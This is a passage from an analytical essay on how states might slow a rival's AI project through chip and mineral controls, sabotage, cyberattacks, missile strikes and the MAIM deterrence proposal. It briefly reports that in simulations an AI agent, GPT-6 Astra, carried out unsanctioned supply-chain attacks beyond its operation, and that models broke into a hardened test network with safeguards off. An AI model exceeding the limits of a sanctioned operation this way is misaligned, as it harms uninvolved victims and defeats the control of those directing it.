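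The civilian purpose of most AI projects would not protect them much either. Osirak was officially a civilian reactor under international inspection, but Israel bombed it because of what Iraq might do with it later. Iraq repeatedly bombed an unfinished Iranian nuclear power station as part of a wider campaign against economic and industrial targets. But a country's largest data centres are more central to its economy than a reactor is, so attacking them would probably harm far more civilian activity and be harder to portray as limited.

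The lack of a clear threshold is a bigger problem. Even with nuclear programmes, which need materials that inspectors can weigh and test, American intelligence misjudged the date of the first Soviet bomb by about four years and the material in China's first bomb. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, treat measuring a country's lead in AI as an unsolved problem. They think outsiders can probably see much of today's leading projects, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. Iran's experience suggests that an attack could make a project harder to observe.

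The most serious objection to the comparison is that governments may have tolerated rivals' bombs because the bombs posed a limited threat. A first bomb mainly helps a country to deter attack. Fuhrmann cites a study of more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001, which found that nuclear-armed states were no better than others at forcing their opponents to give in. If leaders believed that an AI monopoly would let a rival disarm them, they would have a much stronger motive to strike than Johnson had when he considered attacking China in 1964, and his restraint would be a poor guide to theirs. But their strike would have to work against a country able to destroy their cities, which China could not do in 1964.

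A short delay might also be worth more in AI than in nuclear weapons. Six months did little to settle Israel's fears about Iran, because Israel wanted Iran never to have the bomb. A state that was six months behind in AI might only want to catch up, and delaying its rival by six months could be enough if its own project kept running. But the rival would have strong reasons to retaliate against the attacker's data centres, which could set that project back too.

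## Sanctions and control of chips and minerals

A state may be able to set a rival's AI project back by six months without attacking it, by refusing to sell the rival something the project depends on. A leading state can do the same to keep its lead, so economic coercion can be a response to a monopoly attempt or a way to attempt one. Governments have already tried it on a large scale. The United States has restricted China's supply of AI chips since 2022, and China has restricted America's supply of certain minerals.

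### What AI depends on

Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train and run frontier AI. TSMC makes them in Taiwan with lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced of these machines. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, most of it from South Korea, to supply data as fast as they can process it. The United States can restrict sales from all these countries because it claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology, and because its allies have mostly cooperated.

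Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, which governments tried to control in the nuclear age. Chips are harder to get in one respect, because no country can yet make the best ones alone, while a country with uranium deposits can mine its own.

China is stronger in minerals and in energy, the area where an expert quoted by TIME thinks the United States is least competitive. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), and it refines most of the world's rare earths. But AI processors are mostly silicon and use little of these minerals. Manufacturers use gallium in radar and power electronics, germanium in fibre-optic cable, and rare earths in magnets for motors, including those in chipmaking machines. A mineral embargo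 would therefore harm American weapons makers and car factories well before it harmed AI laboratories.

### From the first chip controls to the truce

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which it normally refused. Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip slowed just enough to comply. A year later the department tightened its limits to cover such chips and extended the rule to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. In December 2024 it also restricted high-bandwidth memory.

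China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. In December 2024 it retaliated by banning sales of both, and of antimony, to the United States. In April 2025, during a tariff war, it introduced controls on some rare earths, and in October it greatly widened them, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) recounts. This pressure helped make Washington back down. Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed a truce in South Korea. China suspended the mineral ban and the October controls for about a year, and the United States suspended a new rule extending its blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies.

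American policy on chips has swung back and forth. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a plan to license AI chips worldwide, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption against selling Nvidia's H200, a fairly powerful chip, to China with case-by-case review. But later that year the government demanded a licence for any foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

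In November 2026 the United States tightened the controls again. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centres abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that anyone shipping advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know it will provide companies headquartered in China with more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres already above that limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials suspect that companies there pass them on to China.

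China threatened countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended its suspension of the mineral ban anyway. The truce now runs until 10 January 2027.

### Whether the controls slowed Chinese AI

China has far less AI computing power than the United States. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that since 2022 about 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much better, so its output would be equivalent to about 23 million H100s, compared with 880,000 for Huawei. Memory limits Huawei's production the most. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

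Smuggling makes up part of the shortfall. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The true figure could be less than half that or more than double. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power by renting abroad and another 7% by smuggling. If the United States enforces the new rule strictly, China could lose a large part of its expected supply.

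The effect on China's AI models is less obvious. Epoch AI finds that they have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. The same month, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cited a Stanford index that put the performance gap at only 2.7%. Both estimates can be right, since a small difference in scores may take months to close. The gap hasn't closed, though RAND, in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), had expected China to match American models by the end of 2025. If the shortage of chips were decisive, one might expect the gap to have widened, but it hasn't obviously done so.

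The lag may also have causes other than the controls. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that Chinese laboratories were short of capital as well as chips. Some have learned to manage with less. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models with H800s. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. This shows greater effort but does not establish that the companies made better chips.

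The controls have probably deprived China of a great deal of computing power, and perhaps set its best models back by some months. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same raw processing power as an H100, so the shipment would provide more than three times the processing power of Huawei's output that year.

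### A substitute for force or a reason for it

Many people see sanctions as a safer alternative to an attack, because a government can impose them without killing anyone and lift them if the other side makes concessions. If they slow the rival down, they also reduce the pressure to use force. The record so far is fairly encouraging, since China has responded to four years of chip controls with trade measures of its own, often cautious ones. In August 2026 it answered a series of American restrictions by blacklisting six American entities and tightening its controls on drone exports, a response its commerce ministry called "overall restrained", according to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026). But China has been cautious partly because Xi wants stable relations with Washington before a Communist Party congress in 2027.

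The opposite view is that the target treats the controls as evidence of how the other side will behave once it is stronger. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls were always mainly about advanced AI, not semiconductors. American officials now make this easy to believe by announcing the November rule under the title *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Most sanctions come with a demand, so the target knows how to get them lifted, but the chip controls are meant to preserve a lead, and China can't satisfy them by changing any particular policy.

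Dale Copeland, a political scientist, has a theory of when such fears lead to war. Liberals had long argued that trade keeps the peace because war would interrupt it, while realists argued that states fight to secure goods they depend on. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), Copeland argues that either can happen, depending on whether the dependent state expects trade to continue. Suppose that p is the chance that trade stays open, B is what the state would gain from it, and C is the harm it would suffer if others cut it off. The expected value of trade is then

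pB − (1 − p)C.

If C is three times B, trade is worth having only if the chance that it continues is above 75%. Below that, dependence on trade makes peace less attractive relative to war. A state can reach this point while it is still buying everything it needs, because the calculation depends on how likely it thinks future trade is.

China's leaders already seem reluctant to rely on a chip supplier that might cut them off. In early 2026, eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reported that Beijing had urged some companies to pause purchases of the H200 and use Chinese chips, although Washington was willing to sell. This also suggests that China isn't desperate, since a government that expected the race to be over within months would probably buy every chip it could.

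Copeland's theory concerns a state's trade as a whole, and China still has a lot of trade to lose outside AI. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing was keeping the AI dispute from affecting the wider truce, while retaining a "re-escalation switch". That separation may not last. *The US-China trade war seems to have subsided* (2026) argues that neither side has given the other real assurances, that both are preparing for another round, and that an economic war could become a military one.

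### The oil embargo on Japan

The usual example of sanctions leading to war is Japan in 1941. On 26 July, after Japan moved to occupy southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States. Britain and the Dutch government in exile did the same. Japan could no longer pay for oil without American permission, which American officials stopped giving. The United States had supplied about 80% of Japan's oil, and the three governments together cut off close to 90% of its oil imports. Japan had enough oil in reserve for about two years, or perhaps 18 months if it went to war.

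Each month Japan waited now left it less fuel for a war. On 6 September its leaders decided to complete preparations for war by late October. On 5 November they resolved to attack in early December if talks had failed by then. The prime minister, Hideki Tojo, feared that Japan would become a "third-class nation" in two or three years if it did nothing. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December, 134 days after the freeze.

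Roosevelt may not have intended a complete embargo. Some historians think he meant to let some oil through, and that officials such as Dean Acheson, who helped control Japan's frozen funds, blocked all of it. Others doubt that he was unaware of this. Japan's leaders could see only that the oil had stopped, not whether Roosevelt had intended it. Chinese officials have a similar problem today in interpreting American policy. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, attributes recent American behaviour to agencies with "different practices", but a more worried government might interpret it less charitably.

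Copeland counts the Pacific war as strong evidence for his theory. He traces Japan's expansion partly to earlier fears about access to markets and raw materials, and describes a trap in which a dependent state builds up its forces to protect its supplies and other states respond by restricting its trade. But Japan had reasons to hurry besides oil, and its leaders already thought time was against them when the embargo gave them a deadline. Japan's navy was about 70% as large as America's in 1941, and its planners expected that to fall to about 30% by 1944. Japan had also been fighting in China for four years, and the United States wanted it to withdraw.

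Chips differ from oil in ways that make a similar decision less likely. A navy burns its oil, but chips keep working for years, so a country that can't buy new ones falls behind without running out. If a rival doubled its computing power every year while the country's stayed the same, the country's computing power relative to the rival's would halve each year. That would be alarming, but the country wouldn't face a date when its AI stopped working. Japan could also hope to replace the oil it had lost by seizing the wells in the Dutch East Indies, whereas a country that invaded Taiwan probably couldn't run the chip factories there without foreign parts and engineers.

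China is also much less vulnerable than Japan was. It has its own chip industry, while Japan pumped very little oil. It can withhold minerals that Americans badly need; Japan's main export to the United States was silk. The greatest difference is that Japan's leaders did not have to fear nuclear retaliation.

The comparison with Japan would be closer if leaders came to believe that automated AI research was about to give their rival a decisive advantage. They would then face a deadline set by the rival's progress, much as Japan faced one set by its dwindling fuel supply.

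### What a state that trails could withhold

If China thought the United States was trying to monopolize AI, it could end the truce and stop selling rare earths, gallium and graphite. Such measures can hurt within weeks. After China's first rare earth controls in April 2025, a magnet shortage forced Ford to close a Chicago factory for a week in May. But an AI project would already have many of its chips installed, and the government could give it first claim on scarce materials, so China would have to hurt the rest of the American economy enough to make Washington bargain. Economic pressure helped do that in 2025, when the dispute was about trade. An American government that expected to gain a decisive advantage within months would have more reason to hold out.

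Cutting off supplies for future chips takes longer to work. Huawei stockpiled foreign memory before and after the American restrictions of December 2024, and Epoch AI assumes this stockpile will last until the end of 2026. American companies could stockpile too if they saw a ban coming. China would also suffer more than the United States if the chip trade broke down altogether. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

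America's partners could do more to delay an American project than its rivals could. The Netherlands could stop ASML from servicing its machines, South Korea could withhold memory, and Taiwan could stop making the chips. They would be very reluctant to do so, since they rely on American protection and have less reason than China to fear an American monopoly. Russia has reason to fear one, but it sells little that AI developers couldn't replace.

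A trailing state would therefore have to impose sanctions early, before it had much proof of a monopoly attempt and while it still had profitable trade to lose. If it waited until the rival seemed only months from success, sanctions would probably be too slow, and sabotage or force might be the only options left.

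## Sabotage and strikes against an AI project

A government that thought sanctions would be too slow could send spies, hackers, saboteurs or missiles against a rival's project, or attack the factories in Taiwan that make its chips. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* summarises a July 2025 paper in which Karl Mueller classifies strategic responses, concentrating on preventive actions that would undermine an opponent's AI development. He covers both a state whose rival seems about to win the race and a state that has already built AGI and faces challengers. Mueller thinks uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure to act especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they can't tell how large or close the danger is.

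Leaders who are only partly convinced of the threat are more likely to approve a covert operation than an air strike. But milder options generally delay the project less, so the choice depends largely on how long a delay the attacker needs.

### What decides the delay

Destroying a data centre doesn't destroy what its owners have learned. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and even a trillion weights fit on a hard drive or two. Developers also save copies during training so that they can resume after breakdowns, which are common. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions, mostly because of faulty hardware, but training still ran for more than 90% of the time. If the researchers and a copy of the weights survive an attack, the project has mainly lost computing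 power.

The time a government would need to replace power lost in an attack varies a great deal. In 2024 the American company xAI built a cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days, by its own account, using gas turbines for some of the electricity. Most builders wait longer for a power connection. Using a financial model of data centres, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that the time it takes to get power matters more than energy prices or tax incentives. The model is about investment rather than war, but a government rebuilding after an attack would face the same wait. It would also need advanced chips, which take months to make and package, so taking them from other data centres would be quicker than ordering new ones.

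Meanwhile the project can carry on with whatever survived. Suppose that it needs W more months of work at full strength, that an attack destroys a share f of its computing power, and that the replacements all arrive after R months. If progress is proportional to computing power, the delay is whichever is smaller of

fR and fW/(1 − f).

The delay is fR if the project is unfinished when the replacements arrive, and fW/(1 − f) if it finishes before then. The table shows the delay in months when replacement takes a year.

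| Share of computing power destroyed | Delay with 6 months of work left | Delay with 2 months of work left |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 6 | 2 |
| 90% | 10.8 | 10.8 |

Destroying half of an AI project's computing power delays the project much less if the strike comes near the end, when the attacker is likely to have the best evidence that the threat is real. Only near-total destruction still works well that late.

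The effect of an attack depends on how much of the lost computing power the project can replace from elsewhere. Chan told Congress that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years. If Washington gave one project first claim on the country's data centres, the project could probably replace a single lost site fairly quickly, though paying customers would lose capacity. China would have less capacity to draw on. In either country the surviving sites would have to work together, which is harder when they are far apart.

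### How much delay the attacker needs

If the attacker is g months behind, delays the leader by d months and loses r months to retaliation, it ends up g − d + r months behind. China lags by seven months on average, so delaying the United States by six months would leave it one month behind if the United States did not retaliate. If American retaliation set Chinese developers back four months, they would still be five months behind, and China would have gained two months by attacking a nuclear power.

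Sabotage helps a rival less if the rival learns from the leader's models, because slowing the leader then slows the rival too. If half of the rival's progress came from copying, it would have to delay the leader by 14 months to close a seven-month gap, even if the leader did not retaliate.

The attacker must also deal with the leader's domestic competitors. *AI and Global Security* (2026), a working paper from the Hoover Institution, puts the number of companies in the race at around five, perhaps only two and at most a dozen. If the second-best American company was two months behind the best, wiping out the best one would set the United States back by only two months. A longer delay would require attacks on several companies at once. A single national project that gathered most of the country's chips and researchers in one place would be a much more convenient target, which is a serious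 drawback of the Manhattan-style programme that some Americans want.

IAPS suggests that Russia may have more reason to attack than China, because Russia has no other way to compete. But a six-month delay wouldn't let a state that is years behind catch up. It would help Russia only if Russia spent the time on something else, such as protecting its nuclear forces, or was prepared to attack again. A short delay matters most when the projects are almost level, especially if whichever one automates AI research first then pulls away.

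### Spying and hidden sabotage

Intelligence agencies probably don't need to believe in superintelligence to spy on a rival's AI projects. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their mandate is to conduct espionage and prepare to disrupt a rival's technology "even in low-stakes situations". Spying can speed up the follower without delaying the leader. A stolen model that saves the follower six months of work narrows the gap as much as an attack that delays the leader by six months.

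The access that lets a spy copy a model may also let a saboteur damage it. A company that discovers an intruder often can't tell whether the aim was theft or sabotage, so it may treat ordinary espionage as preparation for an attack. Saboteurs could also gain access through equipment. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that a national project built with existing components could put Chinese "trojan horses" deep inside its data centres, and that moving the supply chains home would take years. The paper describes a risk, not a discovered plot, but any government would find that risk hard to rule out.

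A saboteur inside a project could try to make a training run fail or make the resulting model worse. At least one similar case is public, though no state was involved. In 2024 ByteDance said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project, and it later sued the intern for about $1.1 million. The company denied reports of much larger losses and said its commercial models were unaffected.

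A ruined training run sets the project back at most by the time since the last sound copy of the model was saved, plus the time needed to find and fix the fault. For most runs that would mean weeks or a few months. Suspicion of sabotage could cause a longer delay, because engineers who no longer trust their equipment may have to check all of it. Sabotage also ruins more work the longer it goes unnoticed. Stuxnet's effect on Iran's centrifuges was hidden for a while because centrifuges break down anyway, as AI chips do.

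Secrecy has disadvantages for the attacker too. The attacker may not know whether the sabotage worked, and it can't demand anything in return for stopping. The sabotage might also leave the rival with a model that is almost as capable but behaves less predictably. That would be a poor outcome for a government that mainly feared the rival would lose control of its AI.

Both sides can sabotage each other's AI projects. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in the one-round version both countries end up sabotaging each other. If they did equal damage, the gap between them would stay the same and both would have wasted their effort.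 Real governments deal with each other repeatedly, as the players can in the paper's later models. Each government then has a reason to hold back if it expects the other to do the same, though restraint is hard to check when the sabotage is secret.

### Open cyberattack

An attacker that didn't mind the victim noticing could try to erase a project's data or shut down its computers. AI has made it much cheaper to break into networks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. The network was hardened, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

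The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Nobody was defending the network, and AISI says its test networks generally lack active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts. A leading AI developer should have people and software watching for intruders. The result is therefore stronger evidence that attackers can get in cheaply than that they could stay long enough to do lasting damage.

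Defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses in their own networks. The leading country should benefit most, since it can use its best model before anyone else has one as good. A state that is behind may still have capable tools. In AISI's 2025 tests, models that anyone can download were six to ten months behind the frontier at hacking, and by early 2026 the gap had narrowed. AISI cautions that this does not predict whether downloadable models will match the jumps that came afterwards. The leader could use several months to patch what the follower's models would find, but it would have to patch quickly, and an attacker needs only one weakness that the defenders missed.

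AI agents may also be hard to keep within the limits of an operation. In September 2026, AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks reach a target through its suppliers' software or services. A government that ordered such agents to disable one data centre might find that they had also broken into a bank or a hospital, and would have trouble persuading the victim that this was an accident.

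A successful cyberattack might delay an AI project only briefly. In 2012 attackers wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. The company said it had restored its main internal network services after 11 days, and oil production continued throughout. An AI project depends more on its computers than an oil company does, but if it kept offline copies of its work, it could probably also recover within weeks, unless the attack physically damaged the machines.

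Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, writes that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). States have usually answered past cyberattacks with sanctions, indictments or cyberattacks of their own, which supports his view. But none of those attacks threatened a project that the victim expected to decide the balance of power.

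### Physical sabotage and pressure on staff

AI training is hard to hide and needs a lot of electricity. *Data Center Warfare*, from West Point's Modern War Institute, reports that training can use more than 100,000 chips in one cluster, and that a single run may soon need up to a gigawatt of power, enough for a city. Saboteurs could damage such a site or its power supply without an air force, and their government could deny sending them.

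A single act of sabotage may achieve little. In 2013, unknown attackers damaged 17 transformers at a substation that supplies power to Silicon Valley. The utility avoided a major blackout by rerouting electricity and had the substation working again in about four weeks. A coordinated campaign against several sites could cause a much longer delay, but it would need more people, any of whom might be caught. Investigators could learn from a captured saboteur who ordered the attack, which they usually can't learn from malicious software.

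An AI project's engineers may be harder to replace than its buildings. *AI and Global Security* puts the number of elite AI engineers in the hundreds, few enough for a rival to approach many of them individually. Hiring them away is legal, and it slows the project while speeding up its competitor. Governments already worry about losing them. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear they would give away secrets.

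A government might also blackmail researchers, threaten their families or kill them. Israel's killing of Iranian nuclear scientists may have made an Iranian bomb less likely to work, but AI expertise is more widely spread than knowledge of bomb design. Researchers move between companies and publish some of their methods, and AI is taking over more of their work. Losing a few of the best people might therefore slow a project less each year. A government might get away with one unexplained death, but a series of them would alert the target country's police and spies. It would also turn scientists and the public against the attacker, with little benefit to the attacker's own project.

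### Missile strikes on data centres and power

In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. The attacks show that a state will strike data centres even when they belong to a private company and are in a third country. They show much less about how long a leading AI project would take to recover, because these were cloud facilities serving the region's businesses and governments, and Iran was not trying to stop anyone from building AGI.

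Strikes could also disrupt essential services. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) points out that AI agents now manage complex tasks in emergency response, telecommunications, banking and healthcare. An attacker trying to destroy a training cluster might also interrupt ambulance dispatch. Striking power stations could stop several data centres at once, but it would disrupt services for even more civilians and might not stop sites that generate their own electricity.

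The number of targets depends on how concentrated the project is. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) cites a Chinese government-affiliated institute's count of more than 250 AI data centres built or announced across all of China's regions by mid-2024. Most of these are probably too small to train a frontier model, and some may never open. An attacker could therefore do a lot of damage by hitting a few of the largest. To stop China from moving the work elsewhere, the attacker would have to bomb many more across much of the country, which would clearly go beyond a limited strike.

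Missile strikes could set a project back by a year or more if they destroyed nearly all of its computing power. But they would be impossible to hide, and a victim with nuclear weapons would have strong reasons to retaliate.

### What the CNAS report recommends

In late August 2026, Stokes published *Superpowers and AGI* with CNAS, a report on how AGI might affect competition between the United States and China. Press coverage focused on its discussion of force. The Star ran a typical headline, *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), and Wilkins wrote that Stokes's idea was to "simply bomb their data centers to smithereens".

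In the report, Stokes recommends that the US government run a scenario exercise on how it might intervene if China was about to achieve AGI, and that it prepare to copy or steal a Chinese AGI. He wants officials to examine options including diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military force, though his recommendations don't call for strikes. He discusses bombing data centres, including before China has built an AGI, and notes that conventional weapons could destroy them. But according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, a French account of the report, he calls this the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

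He wants to prepare because the American lead is only a matter of months, so a surprise Chinese breakthrough could put the United States behind. At an event to discuss the report, he said the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. He thinks China's alleged theft of American technology would legally and morally justify stealing a Chinese AGI, though he admits it has been decades since American intelligence agencies were organised to steal technological secrets.

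William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, warned that strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers, and called it the "height of recklessness" to attack data centres over how China might use them. 华侨网's Chinese-language commentary *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026) acknowledged that a think tank's report is not government policy but said discussing such strikes openly would poison the atmosphere.

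Hartung's objection is stronger against a strike than against an exercise. Officials who worked through the options might well find that a strike would gain little time and risk a great deal, and it would be better to learn this before a crisis. The commentary also has a point, because Chinese planners can't be sure that an exercise is only an exercise. A plan to steal a Chinese AGI is easier to justify, since it would help the United States catch up without destroying anything.

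### Force against Taiwan's chip industry

A blockade of Taiwan, or missile strikes on its chip factories, would cut off most of the world's supply of new AI chips. Taiwan does most of the packaging as well as the manufacturing, so factories abroad are not yet a full substitute. When TSMC started making Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona in 2025, it still had to send them to Taiwan for packaging. Replacing the Taiwanese factories would take years. TSMC announced its first advanced Arizona factory in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, even with its suppliers and engineers in Taiwan available to help.

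Like a chip embargo, an attack on Taiwan would come too late to stop a project that was months from success. It might not help China catch up later, either. Epoch AI's estimates imply that at the end of 2025 China had the equivalent of about two million Nvidia H100 chips, and the United States perhaps 14 million. If American companies never received another chip, China would still need more than a decade to catch up at the rate Huawei is expected to produce chips in 2026. Chinese output would probably grow, but China would also lose its supply of foreign chips and memory.

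Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, warned in 2022 that TSMC's chip factories couldn't run without foreign suppliers, in which case seizing them would not help much. In *Broken Nest* (2021), Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy the factories itself if China invaded. That threat might deter an invader who wanted the chips, but it would not deter one who only wanted to keep them from the United States.

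Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10% of its annual output, and the United States might well fight to defend the island. An invasion would therefore be a very bad way to delay a rival's AI. But China has claimed Taiwan since long before AI chips existed, and fear of an American AI monopoly could persuade leaders who were already considering an invasion not to wait.

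## Deterring a monopoly attempt by threatening sabotage

A state might not attempt an AI monopoly if it expected a rival to sabotage any project that came close to achieving one. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this form of deterrence in March 2025 and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They modelled the name on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the situation in which each of two nuclear powers could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike.

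### A forecast and a recommendation

MAIM is both a forecast and a recommendation. The forecast is that states will sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence whether or not this is anyone's official policy. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article in TIME, suggests that the United States might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres if China were close to succeeding, and that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would treat an American project in much the same way.

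The recommendation is for states to make these threats predictable. They would tell each other which projects they could not tolerate, and begin with mild sabotage so that the other side had a chance to back down. They would allow inspections, so that nobody attacked a data centre only running chatbots. They would build data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people.

The forecast could be right even if the recommendation was bad advice. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complained in April 2025 that the proposal blurred the two. Oscar Delaney later separated them in an article for IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and divided the forecast into three premises. He took the United States as the leader and China as the rival, and gave each premise a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true:

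- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
- China then attacks or sabotages American AI development and delays it by at least six months (60%).
- The United States then backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Together these estimates give the forecast about a 25% chance of being right. They also imply a 17% chance of the most dangerous outcome, in which China carries out serious sabotage and the United States does not back down. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, and they count only threats that China carries out. If the threat deterred the United States from racing at all, China would have nothing to sabotage, and MAIM would have worked better than in any case Delaney's figures cover.

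### Whether the rival would fear for its survival

The threat to China is a large gap between American AI and its own. The United States would gain very little by reaching superintelligence a week before China did. *Against racing to AGI* argues that AI at capability level 30 might let its owner dominate a rival at level 15, but that a one-level lead would not necessarily be decisive. Wildeford and Delaney doubted that the leader would get far enough ahead, since China was only about six months behind and could probably steal what it could not build.

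Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, answered their critics in AI Frontiers in September 2025. They argued that automated AI research could widen a small lead, especially if it were fully autonomous, which they call an intelligence recursion. Most of the leading companies are planning for one, and a state can't base its security on the hope that those companies are wrong. A recursion could also end with nobody in control of the result, so even the leader's allies would have reason to worry. AI progress has sped up since then, which supports their argument, but the American lead over China has not clearly widened.

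The critics also questioned whether governments have the foresight to act on such a danger. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many American security officials already understand the argument, and that Chinese analysts are probably just as alert. This reply is more convincing for spying than for attacks, since a leader would need to be much surer of the danger before ordering an attack.

In 2026, RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr challenged a more basic premise, that a single moment will let one country dominate the rest. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields. Biology and strategic decisions may be too complicated for intelligence alone to produce quick gains, and new inventions would still need testing and manufacturing. If he is right, MAIM would have little to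 deter. His argument is stronger for weapons and factories than for AI models, which have improved faster in 2026 than before.

### Whether it would see the danger in time

A state can't deter dangerous projects if it can't tell which ones are dangerous. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, considers this the critical weakness of MAIM. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms and new model designs may matter just as much and are hard to see from outside. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which cost much less to build than comparable American models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations admitted that it had surprised them.

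Arnold sees other difficulties in spying on a rival's AI progress. Progress may come in bursts that end before an intelligence agency has understood them. At least a dozen American laboratories are working on frontier models, some at several sites. A state that fears sabotage has good reason to hide its progress or spread false reports that understate it. Even successful spying can make matters worse, because an agent sent to measure a rival's progress may also steal its methods.

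These problems could lead a state to sabotage a harmless project or overlook a real monopoly attempt. In one of Arnold's examples, American officials see China stockpiling chips and order sabotage, but China is only preparing a national cloud computing service. In another, they miss a powerful new model design and do nothing. Even with a good intelligence service, many alarms would be false if real monopoly attempts were rare. Suppose the service detects nine out of ten real attempts and wrongly reports one in ten harmless projects. If only one project in ten is a real attempt, half of its alarms will be false.

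Arnold's worst case is a spiral in which each government attacks because it expects the other to misjudge its progress and attack first. Rendall and colleagues describe a related danger. A state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a hidden cyberattack had already compromised its systems, so both sides could expect to win.

Strong evidence may not convince everyone either. In 1949 British and American weather planes collected radioactive particles from the first Soviet bomb test. Yet Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recounts that some senior Americans would not believe their nuclear monopoly was over until they saw more evidence. Superintelligence will probably leave no such trace, and people may take time to agree that it exists.

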